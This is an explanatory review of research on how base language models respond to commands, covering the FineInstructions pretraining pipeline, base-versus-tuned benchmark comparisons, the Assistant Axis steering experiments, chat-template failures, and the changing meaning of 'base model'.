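1. **Collect real requests and turn them into templates.** The researchers gathered about 21.5 million queries from chatbot logs, search engines, forums and existing instruction datasets. After filtering, a small model replaced the specific parts of each query with described blanks, which gave about 18 million templates. An example is a request to compare and contrast one entity with another.
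2. **Match templates to documents.** The same small model wrote a description of the kind of document that could answer each template. A second model converted descriptions and documents into lists of numbers that are close together when the contents fit, and the program retrieved six templates per document. Five of the six searches each concentrated on a different part of the document, so that the questions would not all concern its opening.
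3. **Fill in the blanks and find the answer.** A model with 3 billion parameters completed the template from the document and picked out a passage that answers it. It could add a few words at the start, but at least 80% of the answer had to come straight from the document.
4. **Discard bad pairs.** Another model scored each pair from 1 to 5, and the researchers kept those with at least 4.

On one corpus, this produced about 1.08 billion instructions from 4.3 million templates, and no template accounted for more than 0.09% of the instructions. About half of the instructions came from search-engine queries, 27% from questions on Reddit, and 15% from the two chatbot logs, LMSys and WildChat.

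Matching templates to passages and filling them in gives each passage a request, which it seldom has on the web. Li and colleagues did much the same for instruction tuning, but this method produces a corpus that can replace ordinary pretraining text.

### The 1.8-billion-parameter comparison

To test the data, the researchers trained models with 1.8 billion parameters from scratch, some on the original documents and some on transformed versions. They trained each model either four times over a corpus of about 23 billion tokens or once over a corpus of about 300 billion. Every version of a corpus had the same number of tokens, so the pairs from a document could not be longer in total than the document itself, which left room for about three pairs per document.

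The models answered three sets of questions, and language models judged the answers. MixEval draws on academic benchmarks and reports the percentage of correct answers. MT-Bench-101 uses realistic requests, with responses graded out of 10. In AlpacaEval, the judge compares two models' responses directly. The last column shows how often the judge preferred the model trained on FineInstructions to the model in that row.

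| Corpus | Training text | MixEval | MT-Bench-101 | FineInstructions win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 billion tokens | Original documents | 17.8% | 1.9 | 73.6% |
| | Instruction Pre-Training | 19.8% | 2.4 | 68.2% |
| | FineInstructions | 31.7% | 2.8 | – |
| 300 billion tokens | Original documents | 24.0% | 3.5 | 63.6% |
| | WRAP | 22.8% | 3.6 | 65.1% |
| | Nemotron-CC, questions and answers only | 27.1% | 3.4 | 76.1% |
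| | Nemotron-CC, all tasks | 24.5% | 3.6 | 65.9% |
| | FineInstructions | 33.0% | 3.9 | – |

FineInstructions did best on every measure. Because the source documents and token counts were the same, the difference must come from how the researchers rearranged the text, including their use of instruction-tuned models to write and select it. The models trained on Nemotron-CC's questions and answers gave more correct answers on MixEval than those trained on plain documents, but they lost to FineInstructions more often on the everyday requests in AlpacaEval. The researchers suspect that earlier pipelines concentrated on a narrow set of academic question types. That is plausible, and it suggests that adding questions to a corpus is not enough to teach a model to handle the requests people type.

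None of these figures measures how often a model obeys a bare command. The researchers prompted the models trained on ordinary documents with the labels "Instruction:" and "Answer:", and they prompted most of the others in the format of their training data. When they read the responses, they found that every kind of model could respond reasonably well, with few degenerate outputs. So a model trained on ordinary web text, and barely larger than the biggest GPT-2, usually attempted an answer after an "Answer:" label. The clear gain from instruction data was in the quality of the answers. The gain might be larger without labels, where an ordinary base model is more likely to write another command. This is easy to test because the researchers released their models.

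Pretraining on pairs also has drawbacks. The resulting model consistently writes long answers and gives a low probability to short ones, including the options of a multiple-choice test. The researchers did not measure perplexity and concede that ordinary pretraining probably does better on it. Their model learned what follows a user's request but learned less about what follows other text. An ordinary model would probably be better at continuing a list of writing prompts.

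### How much is greater capability?

Base models can now solve many problems that were far beyond GPT-3, and they can do it without worked examples. Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026), in *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, compared the base and tuned versions of models with between 0.6 billion and 1 trillion parameters. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, these are the base models' scores when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning:

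| Base model | No examples | Eight examples |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 86.5% | 83.3% |
| Llama-3B | 56.7% | 73.9% |
| Llama3-70B | 90.8% | 95.4% |
| Kimi-K2 (1 trillion parameters) | 98.9% | 97.9% |

Without examples, the tuned version of Llama3-70B scored 32.7 points lower than the base version, and the tuned version of Kimi-K2 scored 31.2 points lower. Taken at face value, these results would mean that base models follow this kind of request better than models trained to follow requests.

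The scoring explains a good part of these results. A model passed a problem if any of 20 outputs was correct, so a model that gave the right answer in only one attempt out of ten would pass 88% of the time if its attempts were independent. The base models also used a decoding method that starts an output from each of the most probable first tokens and continues each one greedily. After the moon-landing command, this method would try "People" as well as "Explain", and the output that began with "People" could count as a success. The tuned models used ordinary repeated sampling. The scores therefore show that these base models can often produce a correct answer within 20 attempts, but not that they would give one when asked once. Munjal and colleagues leave a comparison with identical decoding to later work.

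Capability depends on more than size. Qwen3-0.6B beat Llama-3B by 30 points with about a fifth of the parameters, so other differences, such as training data, must matter a great deal. GSM8K is also a public test, and recent corpora may well contain similar problems. On MedCalc, a set of clinical calculations that is less likely to have been copied widely, examples helped most of the base models, raising Kimi-K2 from 76.2% to 89.4% and Qwen3-8B from 52.1% to 72.4%. The MedCalc results call for some caution because the base versions of SmolLM-3B and Llama-3B have identical scores in six of the seven categories, which two different models would hardly produce by chance.

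Greater ability probably makes compliance more common indirectly, because a more capable base model that begins an answer is less likely to become incoherent, repeat itself or drift into another document. How often it begins an answer depends on what followed similar commands in the training corpus, not on ability alone.

### Helpful characters before tuning

A model can also answer a command more readily if it already has a helpful character available to write the reply. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for this character in the activations of several models, the numbers that pass from layer to layer as a model processes text. They had instruction-tuned models play 275 roles, such as consultant, jester and ghost, and averaged the activations for each role. They then subtracted the average over the roles from the average for the model's normal behaviour,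 and called the resulting direction the Assistant Axis. Moving a tuned model's activations away from the assistant end made the model more likely to take on other identities.

To find out whether this direction meant anything before tuning, they took it from tuned versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and added it to the activations of the base versions. The prompts were unfinished sentences such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as", since base models "are not trained to take turns or follow instructions". They generated 400 continuations of each prompt at each strength of the added direction, and another model sorted them by content.

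When the models were pushed towards the assistant end, more speakers described supportive and professional work, such as that of therapists and consultants, and more called themselves friendly, kind or helpful. Fewer mentioned a religious or spiritual purpose. Gemma's speakers also became less outgoing and less anxious, while Llama's became less creative and less curious.

Lu and colleagues conclude that tuning mainly builds on helpful human characters from pretraining and later adds other traits, such as being an AI. As further evidence, they ran the tuned Gemma model's role-playing responses through the base model and found that the roles differed along nearly the same main directions in both models. The base model therefore already represented the difference between, say, a consultant and a bard in much the same way.

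This is good evidence that base models can represent a helpful speaker, which fits the simulator view. It is weaker evidence about how they respond to commands. The experiment changed the activations directly, and a command might not have the same effect. The openings were also self-descriptions, which made a human occupation a likely continuation. Both models date from 2024, so their training data could already have included chatbot text. The experiment doesn't show whether the helpful speaker comes from human advice columns, ChatGPT transcripts or both.

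### Chat markers without chat training

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, report that chat-formatted prompts made Qwen3-1.7B-Base produce "token-level gibberish", and conclude that the chat format comes from the training after pretraining. If pretraining had included many conversations in the developers' chat template, the model should at least have handled the template's markers.

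The likely reason is that the markers are special tokens with their own places in the vocabulary. If a token never appears in pretraining, the model never learns what it stands for, so its prediction starts from something close to noise. Spelled-out labels consist of words the model has seen in many documents. A smaller model from the same family handled Thomas's transcript, which used ordinary speaker labels. In Hewitt and colleagues' experiments, the Llama-2 and OLMo base models kept some ability to respond inside a chat template whose markers contained ordinary punctuation.

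The result therefore makes it unlikely that Alibaba pretrained this model on much text with the same markers, but Alibaba may still have used instructions and answers in another layout. To compare the base and tuned versions, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen replaced the template with a plain prefix, "Answer the following question. Question:", and drew 50 outputs per prompt. They counted how often certain words appeared, and found "philosophy" in fewer than 9% of the base model's outputs and 34% of the tuned model's. They did not count how many of the base model's outputs were answers, and they note that the difference in prompt format could explain part of the gap. The finding was incidental and concerns only one model, but it shows that a base model can fail with a chat template and still be usable with plain text.

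### What "base model" now means

In 2020, readers could assume that a "base model" had learned from roughly the same kinds of text, namely web pages, books and articles, but they no longer can. The very small chat models in *Micro Language Models Enable Instant Responses* were base models at the end of pretraining, although they had learned only from dialogues. Models trained only on FineInstructions are also base models, as are models trained on raw documents.

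Some developers still use the term in its older sense. *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025), which describes an open multilingual model, says that foundation models, another name for base models, "have not learned basic skills like answering questions". Its developers therefore also released two instruction-tuned versions, so that people could get some idea of the model's quality by talking to it. Jang and colleagues made the same assumption in 2026 about Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B-v0.3 and Qwen2.5-7B, so they gave the base versions worked examples. Neither group tested the assumption, but it was a sensible precaution for models whose training data outsiders cannot inspect.

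Their experiment shows that base and tuned models still differ. They asked models to choose at random with stated probabilities, such as 70% for one option and 30% for another, and measured how far 200 choices departed from the target, on a scale from 0 (a perfect match) to 1. They then kept the prompt the same and added the parameter changes from instruction tuning to a base model a quarter at a time. The error of Qwen2.5-7B rose from 0.198 with none of the changes to 0.459 with all of them, and OLMo-2's rose from 0.236 to 0.317. Extra pretraining on code and other non-instruction text did not have this effect on Qwen2.5. Tuned models tend to settle on one answer, while base models keep more of the target's spread. This difference may not hold for base models pretrained mainly on instruction pairs, whose output is already skewed towards long answers.

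A study of how "a base model" responds to commands should therefore name the training corpus and give the date of its newest text, which limits how much chatbot writing the corpus can contain. It should also describe any generated questions and answers in the corpus, including their share of the tokens and their layout, since a model may answer commands in one layout and fail in another. If the developer has not published these details, the study can at least report the exact prompt, the decoding settings and the number of outputs, and restrict its conclusion to that model. Otherwise, results from a model trained on a billion instruction pairs and one trained on old web pages could look like contradictory findings about the same kind of system.
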